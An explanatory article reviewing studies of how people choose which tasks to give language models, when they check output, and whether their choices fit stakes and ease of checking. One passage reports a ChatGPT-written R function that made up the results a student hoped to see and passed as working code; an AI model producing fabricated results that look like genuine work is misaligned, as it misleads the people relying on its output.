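# How people decide which tasks to trust a language model with, and whether they are right

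## What it means to rely on a model for some tasks and not others

A large language model, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that produces text in reply to a typed request. People use these models to draft emails, write code, look up facts and ask for advice, but they do not treat all of the output alike. Someone might paste a model's slogans straight into a presentation, look up a date it supplied before repeating it, and never ask it for a list of academic references. A reliance strategy is a person's rule for which tasks to give a model, which outputs to check and which tasks to keep back. People can follow such a strategy without being able to state it. Researchers who study how people use computers want to know where these strategies come from, and whether the tasks people hand over are the ones with lower error rates.

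### Trust, reliance and checking

Trust is an attitude, the belief that a model will do a task well, whereas reliance is the behaviour of acting on what the model produced. The distinction predates language models. In *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on people working with automatic machinery, Lee and See defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Trust makes reliance more likely but does not determine it. An operator who trusts a machine may still not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

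People also rely on tools they distrust. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), based on a survey of more than 49,000 software developers, found that use of AI tools was rising while trust in their output was falling. According to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), 84% of respondents used AI tools or planned to, and 47.1% used them daily, yet 46% distrusted the tools' accuracy and only 33% trusted it. Because 84% and 46% add up to well over 100%, many developers must be using, or planning to use, tools whose accuracy they distrust.

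People can rely on a model they don't fully trust, because they can check its output before acting on it. They can compare it with a source, run it, ask another model or draw on their own knowledge. A programmer who tests every piece of generated code needs little faith in the code. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for watching what people do. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

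### Four outcomes

Appropriate reliance usually means using a model's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Since the output can be right or wrong and a person can use or reject it, there are four possible outcomes. Their names in the table come from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on how people respond to AI advice.

| | The answer is right | The answer is wrong |
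|---|---|---|
| The person accepts it | Correct adherence | Detrimental adherence (overreliance) |
| The person rejects it | Detrimental override (underreliance) | Corrective override |

Overreliance is acting on output that is wrong. Underreliance covers slightly more than its cell in the table because it also includes never asking for output that would have been right.

Researchers often report appropriate reliance as the share of trials on which people accept right advice or reject wrong advice, but this figure can mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the AI's advice was right on 75% of trials, so a participant who accepted all of it would have scored 75%. Participants who saw only the overall advice scored 61.8%. When the experimenters added explanations and separate advice for each kind of input, the score rose to 66.9%. Participants had become no better at telling right advice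 from wrong, but they accepted more advice, which raises the score when most of the advice is right.

Discrimination, the ability to tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones, did not improve here. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring it separately from the amount of reliance, defined as how often a person takes the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own. The method compares the person with an ideal decision-maker who accepts the same number of recommendations but picks the best ones to accept. The difference between their scores is the loss from poor discrimination. Any further difference between that ideal and one who can accept any number of recommendations is the loss from relying too much or too little. Because the scores are based on payoffs, mistakes that lose little have little effect on them.

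The table above can also count a good decision as a mistake because of bad luck. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure, they should take the AI's advice, but on the rare occasion when the advice is wrong, the table will record overreliance. Fok and Weld call this scoring "outcome-graded" and prefer a "strategy-graded" standard, under which a person should accept advice when they can expect the AI to do better than they would. The strategy-graded standard is fairer because people choose a reliance strategy before they know which answers will turn out wrong. It is also harder to apply, because someone has to estimate how often the person and the AI would each be right.

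### Three decisions

The table starts after the model has answered. By then the person has decided to give the model the task and may have decided whether to check the output, but they still have to decide whether to use it. Studies often don't separate these three decisions. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants answered a question themselves, saw the AI's advice and could then revise their answer. This design can measure whether people use an output, but not whether they would keep a task from the model, because the experimenter has already given the model the task.

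*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) describes a thought experiment in which two analysts ask the same model for a one-page brief containing figures from three companies' filings, a job that takes ninety minutes by hand. One checks the draft against the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six minutes without checking it. Both gave the model the task and used the result, so they differ only in whether they checked it. The second analyst finished twenty-eight minutes sooner but left two wrong figures in the brief.

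Users seem to treat checking a model's answer as a separate decision from using the model. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reports that a quarter of interview participants said they decided whether to check based on the possible consequences of an error, while 11% said they did not check at all.

Whether people give a model a task depends on the checking that will follow. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), another interview study, found that a model saved time only where prompting it, checking its output and fixing its mistakes were together less work than the old way. Participants also withheld some tasks that the model could in principle have done, which limited how much they had to check. So a person may withhold a task even if they think the model would probably get it right.

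*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a worker who decides whether to delegate a task and how much effort to put into verifying the result. In the model, the best choice is always one of three options: doing the task by hand, delegating it and verifying the result, or delegating it without verifying. Near the boundaries between these options, a tiny difference in a worker's ability to spot errors can change which one is best.

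### When checking pays

A short calculation shows when an output is worth checking. Let p be the probability that the output is wrong, L the loss from acting on an error, and c the effort of checking. The check catches an error with probability d, and repairing a caught error takes effort r. L, c and r are in the same unit, say minutes, and we assume the check never flags a correct output as wrong.

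Using the output unchecked costs p·L on average. A person who checks pays c every time. With probability p·d there is an error and the check catches it, which costs r to repair. With probability p·(1 − d) there is an error that slips through, at a cost of L. The expected costs are therefore:

- unchecked use: p·L
- checked use: c + p·d·r + p·(1 − d)·L

Subtracting the cost of checked use from the cost of unchecked use leaves p·d·(L − r) − c. Checking pays when this is positive, that is, when

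**p·d·(L − r) > c**

The left-hand side is the average loss that the check prevents.

In an invented example, a person asks a model to look up a figure that will go into a contract. The model is wrong 5% of the time (p = 0.05), and a check catches 90% of errors (d = 0.9). Acting on a wrong figure wastes 100 minutes, repairing a caught error takes 2 and checking takes 1. The left-hand side is 0.05 × 0.9 × (100 − 2) = 4.41, which is more than 1, so the person should check. Checking cuts the expected time lost from 5 minutes to 1.59, including the check itself.

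Now take a list of slogans, of which 60% are useless (p = 0.6). Anyone who looks carefully at a useless slogan will recognise it as useless (d = 1), and the careful look again takes 1 minute. A useless slogan wastes only 0.5 minutes if it stays on the list, and replacing it takes 0.2 minutes. The left-hand side is 0.6 × 1 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.18, which is less than the 1 minute needed to check, so the person should not check the slogans. Checking would raise the expected time lost per slogan from 0.3 to 1.12 minutes.

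Only the slogans should go unchecked, even though they are wrong twelve times as often as the lookup. No error rate would justify checking them, because the check would save only 0.3 even if every slogan were bad. Checking the lookup is worthwhile once its error rate passes about 1.1%. A good reliance strategy therefore need not follow error rates alone, and someone who freely uses a model for a task it often gets wrong may not be making a mistake. The stakes, meaning what a person loses by acting on a wrong output, can outweigh a large difference in accuracy.

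The chance of catching an error depends on the person as well as the task. Suppose someone without the right background would catch only one error in five when checking the contract figure. The left-hand side drops to 0.98, just under the time the check takes, so checking no longer saves time on average. But using the figure unchecked still has an expected loss of 5 minutes. If this person could find the figure by hand in 2 minutes without error, it would be sensible to do that instead of using the model. Even the skilled checker, whose expected total is 1.59 minutes, would save time with the model only if writing the prompt took less than 0.41 minutes.

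Ease of checking can thus matter more than a low error rate. *The Checking Problem* (2026), an analysis of AI in regulated firms, makes this argument about whole categories of work. A tool that copies fields out of documents is worth using even if someone reviews everything, because checking its output takes far less effort than producing it. A tool is not worth using for work that depends on judgement, where checking takes nearly as much effort as making the decision oneself.

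Lijo treats checking time as something a person can vary. In his example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten minutes, and missing it wastes ten hours. Checking then saves time whenever the model is wrong more than about 0.85% of the time. He also calculates how much time a worker loses by misjudging the model's error rate, when that rate is high enough (above roughly 8.5% in this example). A worker who thinks the model errs a tenth as often as it does will check too briefly and seem about 12 minutes faster per task, but will lose 33.5 minutes once the damage from missed errors is counted. A worker who is too suspicious, and thinks it errs ten times as often as it does, will lose only about 7 minutes.

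Whether a strategy is good can depend on whose loss is used for L in the formula. The analyst who skipped the check saved her own time and left somebody else to deal with the errors. Huang and colleagues give the worker and the employer different stakes in their model, and they find that a worker can delegate too much from the employer's point of view while choosing rationally from their own.

### From autopilots to chatbots

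Engineers worried about appropriate reliance long before chatbots existed. Lee and See open their review with two accidents in which people trusted automation too much. Pilots failed to take manual control from an autopilot as it crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. The review also describes operators in some paper mills who rejected automated controllers and so risked losing the benefits of automation. Lee and See call the first kind of failure misuse and the second disuse, terms they take from Parasuraman and Riley's earlier work on automation. Later researchers call them overreliance and underreliance.

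Lee and See also used the term calibration for how closely trust matches what a machine can do. Researchers still use the term for language models, where it means agreement between how often a person expects a model to be right and how often it is. Another of their terms, functional specificity, describes trust in particular functions of a machine rather than in the machine as a whole. For example, someone might trust a chatbot to write slogans but not to provide references.

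Makers of AI products have kept the old standard. Vorvoreanu's talk on Microsoft's work on its Copilot assistant, *Fostering appropriate reliance on AI*, describes the aim as helping people accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones. *Appropriate reliance on Generative AI* (Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, 2024), a review of about 50 papers, lists poor performance by the person and the AI together, and people abandoning the product, among the consequences of failure in either direction.

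The standard is harder to apply to a general-purpose model than to an autopilot. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) points out that a conversation has no single moment at which the user accepts or rejects advice, and that an early suggestion may shape everything the user writes afterwards. A long answer can be partly right. A user may accept its argument but ignore its recommendation, and it is unclear whether that counts as reliance. For career advice or emotional support, there may be no agreed right answer at all. The paper suggests judging reliance by whether users achieve their goals. This works better for open-ended tasks, but it has the same problem with luck that Fok and Weld described.

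Users also face a practical difficulty because a language model comes with no list of functions, unlike an autopilot, which has a handful of modes that a pilot can learn. They need some idea of p, d and L for each new kind of request, usually without ever having seen an error rate.

There are three competing explanations of how people decide which tasks to trust a language model with. The first is that they choose sensibly, giving the model work in which errors do little harm or are easy to catch. The second is that they misjudge where models fail, because models succeed at some hard tasks and fail at others that look easier. Researchers call this uneven pattern the jagged frontier. The third is that the task matters less than who is asking and how the answer is worded.

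## Which tasks people trust, check and withhold

All three explanations assume that people treat some tasks differently from others. A common summary is that people trust language models for brainstorming but not for facts. How accurate this is depends on whether "trust" means rating a model highly for a task, using its output without checking it, or giving it the task at all.

### What students say they trust

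Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, asked 115 students at the University of Edinburgh how far they trusted ChatGPT with eleven tasks, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely"). The average ratings were:

| Task | Mean trust (out of 5) |
|---|---|
| Summarising | 3.05 |
| Explaining | 3.02 |
| Coding | 3.01 |
| Proofreading and editing | 2.94 |
| Information gathering | 2.86 |
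| Writing | 2.79 |
| Translating | 2.73 |
| Idea generation | 2.73 |
| Problem-solving | 2.52 |
| Entertainment | 2.22 |
| Sourcing references | 2.19 |

Students trusted ChatGPT slightly more for gathering information than for generating ideas, the reverse of the common summary, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .368). They trusted it significantly less for ideas than for summaries or code, and less for references than for either ideas or information. The ratings therefore support the claim that students distrust the references a model supplies, but they don't show a general distrust of its facts. Students also trusted it about as little for entertainment, where accuracy hardly matters, as for references.

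(The text of the paper lists information gathering among the three most trusted tasks, but the averages put it fifth.)

None of these averages is far from the midpoint of the scale, and the highest is only 0.86 points above the lowest. Individual students' ratings also varied a good deal around each average, with a standard deviation of about 1 for every task. Many students must therefore have trusted ChatGPT's references more than other students trusted its summaries.

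Bouyzourn and Birch interviewed four of the students, whose comments help to explain the ratings. One, whom they call Ishaan, trusted ChatGPT to gather information until he looked up its references and found that they did not exist. Ella, who studied modern languages, was happy to start from a list of its ideas but would never trust it to give her a finished product. She complained that its prose sounded good when she skimmed it but had little substance. Her complaint was about quality, not accuracy, and a student who found ChatGPT's ideas dull might well rate it low for idea generation but keep using it.

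Many students used ChatGPT even for tasks on which it scored below the midpoint. More than half had used it to generate ideas, and more than half to gather information. Sourcing references was among the less common uses, so it was the closest to a task these students withheld.

People's trust can also vary within a single category of task. Tom, a computer science student, trusted ChatGPT to debug code because "either it gets it right or I still have the bug", but he would not trust it to write more than 30 or 40 lines. Both tasks count as coding, so a single trust rating for coding would hide this difference.

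In the same survey, trust in ChatGPT overall averaged about 3.2, higher than for any of the eleven tasks, although the comparison is rough because the scales had different labels. Asking people only about their overall trust in a chatbot may therefore produce higher ratings than asking about particular tasks.

Students who trusted ChatGPT's references more also tended to trust it more overall. The correlation was .31, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Overall trust had a correlation of .23 with trust in ChatGPT for information gathering and almost zero with trust in it for idea generation. Bouyzourn and Birch interpret the result for references as automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. Their data can't establish this, because they did not test whether students accepted false references. A simpler explanation is that students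 who are asked about trust in general think about whether ChatGPT is accurate, not whether its ideas are good.

### What frequent users say they check

The summary does much better on checking. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 chatbot users from technology-oriented online communities, 91% of whom used a chatbot at least once a week. One question asked which kinds of output they always verified, and they could choose more than one:

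| Kind of output | Share who always verify it |
|---|---|
| Factual content | 68.0% |
| Numbers | 51.6% |
| Work-related output | 47.7% |
| Creative ideas | 36.6% |

Another 8.5% said they rarely verified anything. Participants were nearly twice as likely to say they always checked facts as they were to say they always checked creative ideas.

The exact percentages deserve less weight than their order. The categories overlap, since a report for work may be full of facts and numbers. Participants who never ask for creative ideas would presumably leave that box empty, so the 36.6% may understate how often people check ideas when they do ask for them. People may also exaggerate how much they check, because checking sounds responsible.

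Pyae also tested whether people check because they distrust the model. Only 36.6% of participants agreed with the statement "I generally trust the chatbot's answers", while 67.3% agreed with "Before I act on chatbot information, I double-check it". If distrust made people check, those who trusted less would check more, but there was almost no correlation between the two ratings (r = .01, 95% confidence interval −.15 to .17). Pyae concludes that people check routinely, much as they proofread, whether or not they trust the chatbot. One participant wrote that they usually trust its responses and always check them.

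This result is a little uncertain, partly because five participants gave the same answer to all ten rating questions. Anyone who marks "agree" for every question is counted as both trusting and careful, which pushes the correlation upwards. When Pyae removed these five, the correlation moved to −.12, with an interval from −.28 to .04. That is still evidence against a strong link between distrust and checking, but distrustful people may check somewhat more. Measuring each attitude with a single question also makes a real link harder to detect, because careless answers tend to pull a correlation towards zero.

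A correlation of this kind is also limited in what it can show about tasks, because it compares people with other people. If every participant distrusted a chatbot's references and checked them, but trusted its summaries and did not check them, each would be checking where their trust was lowest. Their general trust and general checking could still be unrelated. Pyae measured trust only in general, so the survey does not show whether people check the tasks they trust least.

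The participants' own accounts suggest that they doubted some things more than others, a difference the overall trust score doesn't show. In 108 written comments about trust and doubt, the most common reasons for doubt were mathematical errors and invented references.

People also deal with poor output by asking the chatbot to revise it. Three-quarters of Pyae's participants (75.2%) said they often asked it to rephrase, shorten or improve its answer, which is more than said they double-checked. Pyae did not ask which tasks this applied to, but it seems a natural response to a weak slogan or a clumsy paragraph, and a question about verification would not measure it.

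### What users do in recorded conversations

Surveys depend on people describing their own habits accurately. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) instead examined 489,283 exchanges from 98,007 real conversations, counting a model's answer and the user's next message as one exchange. The conversations came from ShareChat, a collection of conversations that people had shared publicly, and WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from people who had agreed to have them recorded.

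Biswas and Lin used a language model to label the exchanges. It first had to decide whether the answer contained a claim or recommendation that someone could check, and whether the user's reply engaged with it. About a quarter of the exchanges failed this test. The other 368,644 each received one of three labels, which Biswas and Lin illustrate with an invented example. An assistant cites an agency's official notice and says that applications close on Friday. The user might then do one of the following:

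- **Checking:** The user asks where the notice says so. This label covers requests for evidence, for the grounds of a claim or for confirmation, as long as the user offers no competing answer.
- **Challenging:** The user replies that the notice says Monday. This label covers any reply that disputes the answer or proposes a correction, even if the user is the one who is mistaken.
- **Accepting:** The user carries on without questioning the answer. They need not say that they agree.

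A message that both asks for evidence and offers a correction counts as challenging. Biswas and Lin group checking and challenging as scrutiny, which they found in 28.7% of the exchanges that passed the first test.

A human reviewer checked a sample of the labels and agreed with 89% of the checking labels, 92% of the challenging labels and 81% of the accepting labels. This shows that most of the labels are reasonable, but not how many instances of checking the model missed, because the reviewer assessed the checking label only on exchanges where the model had applied it.

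To compare topics, Biswas and Lin took the 18,847 conversations with at least five labelled exchanges and picked out the tenth with the highest rates of scrutiny. In these "scrutiny-heavy" conversations, users questioned or disputed at least about 70% of the answers. If topic made no difference, about 10% of the conversations on each topic would be scrutiny-heavy. The actual shares were 14.0% for technical help, 12.4% for information seeking and 5.2% for writing.

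People who came for information questioned the model more than people who came for help with writing, which agrees with what Pyae's participants said about themselves. But writing is an imperfect stand-in for brainstorming, because it could include a cover letter or an edited report as well as a list of ideas. The topic labels also come from the first message in each conversation, so they miss any later change of subject.

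The figure for technical help is harder to reconcile with the Edinburgh ratings, where coding was one of the most trusted tasks. One explanation is that errors in code are often easy to notice. A programmer who runs faulty code and gets an error message will probably tell the model, which counts as challenging it even if the programmer had no suspicions beforehand. The rate of scrutiny therefore depends on how often the model is wrong and how easily users notice, as well as on how inclined they are to doubt it. Biswas and Lin did not assess whether the answers were correct, so they cannot separate these three factors.

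### How little the topic predicts

The differences between topics are clear, but they are a poor guide to what a user will do next. Biswas and Lin tried to predict whether users would accept, check or challenge an answer in held-out conversations. They scored the predictions by AUC, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. An AUC of 0.6 means roughly that, given one exchange with a particular label and one without it, the prediction ranks the one with the label higher 60% of the time.

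Predictions based on the topic, the type of request and the position in the conversation had an AUC of 0.592. Predictions based on eleven features of the answer itself, such as links, expressions of uncertainty and appeals to authority, had an AUC of only 0.551. Combining all of these with the identity of the model and the length of the answer gave an AUC of only 0.621.

The features of the answer predict so little partly because the ones that make much difference are rare. When the model refused part of a request, the ratio of checking to accepting was 83% higher, but refusals appeared in fewer than 1% of the exchanges. Expressions of uncertainty were more common, but the ratio was only 10% higher when an answer contained one.

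Tasks may matter more to users than the weak result for topic suggests. Biswas and Lin sorted conversations into only seven topics, and people may care about much finer distinctions. Someone might accept a film's release date but question a tax deadline, though both answer requests for information. Sorting by topic would also miss Tom's distinction between debugging and writing long programs.

Scrutiny also varies between conversations, and these differences account for 20.7% of its total variation. The rest is between exchanges in the same conversation. The between-conversation share falls only slightly, to 18.4%, after adjusting for topic, model, length and several other factors.

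This clustering arises mostly because some conversations contain a lot of scrutiny throughout, rather than because users who catch a mistake become more wary of the next answer. Scrutiny was 25.5 percentage points more likely after an exchange that contained scrutiny than after one that did not. But when Biswas and Lin compared exchanges within the same conversation, the difference shrank to between −2.9 and 7.6 points, depending on the method.

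It is unclear why they do this. The user may be cautious by temperament, the task may be important, or the model may be doing badly. Biswas and Lin analysed conversations without following individual users from one to the next, so they could not tell a wary person from a difficult task.

### Checks that the logs miss

A chat log records only what the user types to the model, so it misses any checking done elsewhere. Suppose the model says that applications close on Friday. A user who confirms the date in another browser tab and then asks about the form looks the same in the log as one who believed the answer without checking. A programmer who tests the model's code, finds that it works and moves on to the next function also counts as accepting the answer. If a user learns from another source that an answer was wrong and gives up on the chatbot, there is no next message, so the exchange drops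 out of the data.

The scrutiny rate of 28.7% is therefore not the share of answers that people check. It is compatible with Pyae's finding that two-thirds of frequent users say they double-check before acting, because much of that checking may happen outside the chat.

In the recorded conversations, 31.9% of answers appealed to research, experts, reports or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. Some links may have appeared on screen but been lost from the saved copies. Users who wanted to see the evidence usually had to ask for it or find it themselves. The logs include those requests but not searches made elsewhere, so they probably undercount checking, especially for things that are easy to look up, as many facts are.

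### Which tasks people give to chatbots

The largest surveys of the general public come from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and they concern use more than trust. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that 49% used chatbots. They asked about nine uses:

| Use | Share of chatbot users | Share of all adults |
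|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 86% | 42% |
| Tasks at work (people in paid work only) | 63% | 38% |
| Fun or entertainment | 51% | 25% |
| Creating or editing images or videos | 48% | 24% |
| Medical advice | 42% | 20% |
| Diet and fitness information | 40% | 20% |
| News | 27% | 13% |
| Emotional support or advice | 20% | 10% |
| Companionship | 8% | 4% |

Whether a task calls for a factual answer doesn't by itself explain whether people give it to a chatbot. Searching for information is the most common use by a wide margin, but only 27% of chatbot users get news from chatbots. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) puts the share of all adults who used them to learn about the elections at 8%. The two least common uses on the list, emotional support and companionship, have little to do with facts.

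Low use does not always mean that people are withholding a task, since they may have no need of it or may already have a newspaper they like. Gottfried and colleagues asked about reasons only among people who did not use chatbots at all. Of these, 45% said that distrust of the information was a major reason and another 30% called it a minor one, so for some people doubts about accuracy are a reason to withhold every task. Lack of interest (60%) and worries about personal data (54%) were more common as major reasons.

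Health is a useful test because mistakes can be serious and the answers are hard for a layperson to judge. In *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 and found that 34%, or about two-thirds of chatbot users, used chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons. A quarter of all adults used them to work out what was causing their symptoms. Among chatbot users, half asked about the causes of symptoms, 44% about treatments, 42% about a diagnosis from a doctor and 39% about lab results, while 29% used a chatbot to help decide whether to see a doctor (Pew Research Center, *American Trends Panel Wave 195*, 2026).

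Two-thirds is much more than the 42% of chatbot users who said in February that they used chatbots for medical advice. Overall use rose only from 49% to 51% between the surveys, so question wording probably explains most of the difference. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a blood test may not consider that medical advice. Estimates of which tasks people withhold can therefore change a lot depending on how finely a survey divides the tasks.

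Kikuchi and colleagues report that, among people who used chatbots for health information, 47% found it extremely or very helpful and 48% somewhat helpful. These ratings are not evidence that the information was right, since a wrong explanation can seem as helpful as a correct one until something goes wrong. According to ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026), a poll by the health research organisation KFF found that 29% of Americans used AI for health information at least monthly. Of these users, 56% were confident they could tell true information from false, but the poll did not test whether they could.

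People can also use chatbots for something they doubt helps anyone. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 39% of adults thought chatbots did more to hurt than to help people who used them for loneliness, while 19% thought the opposite. Adults under 30 are more likely than older people to use chatbots for emotional support, yet about half of them expected chatbots to harm people who used them for loneliness. On the separate question of AI used by doctors and insurers, Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, found people most open to AI translating for patients and least open to it deciding insurance claims.

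### Why checking and trust give different answers

People thus use models for both brainstorming and facts, but they check the facts more often and are especially wary of references. The idea that they trust models for brainstorming and not for facts describes their checking fairly well but their stated trust poorly.

People's trust ratings and checking habits differ because a trust rating mostly reflects how good they expect the output to be, while the decision to check also depends on the stakes and how easy checking is. In the earlier example of the slogans and the contract figure, someone could reasonably give the model a low rating for slogans and a high one for figures, yet always check the figures and never the slogans. That person would contradict the common summary on trust but fit it on checking, much as the two surveys do.

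The word "verify" probably widens the gap between 68.0% and 36.6%. People can usually judge a list of ideas just by reading it, and few would call that verification. A wrong date looks just like a right one, so checking it takes a separate step, which people are more likely to remember and report.

It may also reflect who answered, because Bouyzourn and Birch asked one group about trust task by task, and Pyae asked another about checking by type of output. Neither study asked the same participants about both trust and checking for one list of tasks, which would be the most direct test of how the two are related.

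Both groups were also unusual. Of the 115 Edinburgh students, 77 studied computer science and were probably better able than most people to test code. Bouyzourn and Birch found that these students differed significantly from the others only in trusting ChatGPT more for editing and writing, but with just 38 students in the comparison group, they could easily have missed other moderate differences. Students in any subject also have a particular reason to worry about invented references, because whoever marks their essays may look the references up.

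Pyae's participants were young and technical. More than half were between 18 and 24, and three-quarters worked or studied in computing or engineering. Two-thirds used chatbots every day, compared with about half of the chatbot users in the survey by Gottfried and colleagues. Heavy users tend to be more trusting. In Edinburgh, students who used ChatGPT more than once a week rated their overall trust in it at 3.43, compared with 2.85 for the rest. That 0.58 gap is larger than the gap between summarising and idea generation. Pyae's results don't include people who distrust chatbots enough to avoid them, or most of the people who have tried one and rarely used it again.

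The general public therefore probably trusts language models less than these samples suggest. It is harder to say whether the public also checks less. People without technical training may know less about how models fail, but those who trust a chatbot less may be more careful with it. The conversation logs are also biased, because people choose which conversations to share on the web and may prefer ones in which the model said something foolish. Scrutiny was higher in the publicly shared collection (30.3%) than in the other (25.2%). The best-supported part of the pattern is that people check facts more often than creative work, since it appears in both a survey and a set of logs, which covered different people and used different methods.

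## The view that people sort tasks sensibly, by stakes and ease of checking

On this view, people save effort. They give a model tasks where an error would do little harm or would be obvious at once. They check its output where an error would do serious harm, and they do a task themselves when checking would take about as long as doing it. Sorting tasks this way gives much the same result as the checking rule, without requiring anyone to do the arithmetic.

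### Why debugging suits a model

Debugging is the clearest case. A programmer can already test any proposed fix by running the program again to see whether it still fails. If the fix doesn't work, they are back where they started, as Tom, the Edinburgh computer science student, pointed out. Suppose asking the model and testing its answer takes 2 minutes, while fixing the bug by hand takes 30. A model that succeeds only one time in ten will still save a minute on average.

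Programmers do sort tasks this way. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025), the company that makes Claude surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Debugging was the most common daily use (55%), followed by understanding existing code (42%) and adding new features (37%). Interviewees said they delegated work that was self-contained, easy to verify or unimportant, such as throwaway research code. One recommended Claude for everything where "validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort". They mostly kept high-level design for themselves, and more than half said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. These employees know unusually well how the model fails, so they are more likely than most users to sort tasks sensibly.

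Developers elsewhere divide tasks in a similar way. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) observed 13 experienced developers and surveyed 99. They used coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write code and take actions such as running commands, for straightforward, repetitive work but not for core business logic. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use such agents. About half gave them a lot of autonomy for testing (53%) and documentation (51%), but fewer did so for security and compliance (39%) or planning (34%). The most common reason for working without an agent was that doing the task by hand would be faster or easier (59%), and 38% said guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the task itself.

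Individual developers varied widely around those averages. The type of activity accounted for only 2.1% of the variation in autonomy, while differences between developers accounted for 27.6%, so no single list of "safe" tasks describes what most developers do. Developers may still be sorting tasks sensibly, since much of the remaining 70.3% may come from each of them dividing up their work differently.

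People also divide up tasks for reasons that have nothing to do with errors. Half of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed sometimes kept a task to understand the problem or practise a skill. Anthropic's staff estimated that they wouldn't have enjoyed 44% of the work they did with Claude. A defender of the view can count boredom as a drawback of doing a task by hand, but if every preference is counted this way, the view fits any division of tasks and so predicts nothing.

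The tasks people hand over also change over time. In a separate analysis of coding sessions, Anthropic found that the share spent on debugging fell by nearly half over seven months, as people handed over more work from start to finish. Bug fixes presumably did not become harder to check, so a likelier explanation is that users came to expect success on bigger tasks. That would mean they respond to how often they think the model makes mistakes, as well as to stakes and ease of checking.

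### How graduate students draw the line

*If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* gives the most detailed account of people setting such limits outside software companies. Its authors interviewed 36 graduate students at one American research university between May and September 2025, 35 of whom used language models. They describe continued use as a cycle. A failure alerts the student to a risk, the student finds a way to reduce it (mitigation) and then finds a reason to live with whatever risk is left (justification). The next failure starts the cycle again. Four of the habits they counted bear directly on how students sort tasks:

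| Habit | Students (out of 36) |
|---|---|
| Boundary-setting: ruling out certain uses of the model | 35 |
| Task compartmentalization: defending a use because the task is tedious and errors in it do little harm | 33 |
| Checking output outside the model | 31 |
| Friction-based abandonment: giving up the model for a particular task because it is too much trouble | 22 |

The figures count every student who described a habit, however rarely they practised it. The 35 is also weaker support for the view than it looks, because only some students ruled out using a model for high-stakes writing. Others were protecting their personal data, avoiding emotionally sensitive conversations, or keeping for themselves work they thought was good for their minds.

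People's decisions to stop using a model for a task fit this view better. One student stopped asking models for research papers because they kept inventing them, and sifting out the fakes would take at least as long as finding real papers. Not asking at all may be wiser when a mistake can't be undone, as when another student asked about sterilising laboratory specimens and was advised to put ethanol on live frogs, which would have killed them.

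The most detailed case is a doctoral student who at first gave ChatGPT nearly all of their coding in R, a programming language for statistics, and in time forgot basics such as how to set up a table of data. The student later spent two hours trying to get ChatGPT to rearrange data in a complicated way, without understanding the operation well enough to ask for it, and then learned how to do it in half an hour from documentation and videos. Soon afterwards, a graph stayed the same no matter what data went into it. ChatGPT had written a function that made up the results the student was hoping to see, and the student had accepted it as part of working code without noticing.

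After that, the student went first to Stack Overflow, Google Scholar and the official documentation, and used the model as a last resort. The student still used it to start literature searches and to get answers that "don't have to be like a hundred percent accurate". New lab rules against using it to enter data or generate writing helped the student stick to these limits.

The later rule is what the view predicts. The earlier one must also have looked sensible, since code is supposed to be easy to check. But running the program tested only whether it ran, and a program that makes up its results can run without errors. Debugging has the same weakness, because a change can remove an error message without fixing the fault. By handing over all the coding, the student had also lost some of the knowledge needed to catch the error. In the checking rule, d was lower than it seemed and was probably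 falling.

The interviewers labelled their transcripts using a codebook that includes the label "contradictory trust allocation". It covers people who trust a model with coding, brainstorming or personal advice but distrust it for work that may seem simpler, such as summaries, citations and basic calculations. Most of the contradiction goes away once we consider how people would discover an error. A programmer can run code, and a bad idea wastes only a moment. A citation looks equally good whether or not the paper exists, and the only thorough way to check a summary is to read the article, which is the work the summary was meant to save. Personal advice is harder to explain, because a bad decision about money or a friendship can do serious harm that may take months to show. Someone who trusts a model with that, but not with sums they could redo on a calculator, is not sorting by stakes or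 by ease of checking.

### Checking by consequences and by feel

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* reports a survey of 192 people in German-speaking countries, conducted in the winter of 2024–25 with mostly open questions. Of the 187 who used language models, 38% said they always verified the output and 51% said it depended on the situation. One participant trusted an answer completely when errors were acceptable, but only 70–80% when it had to be right.

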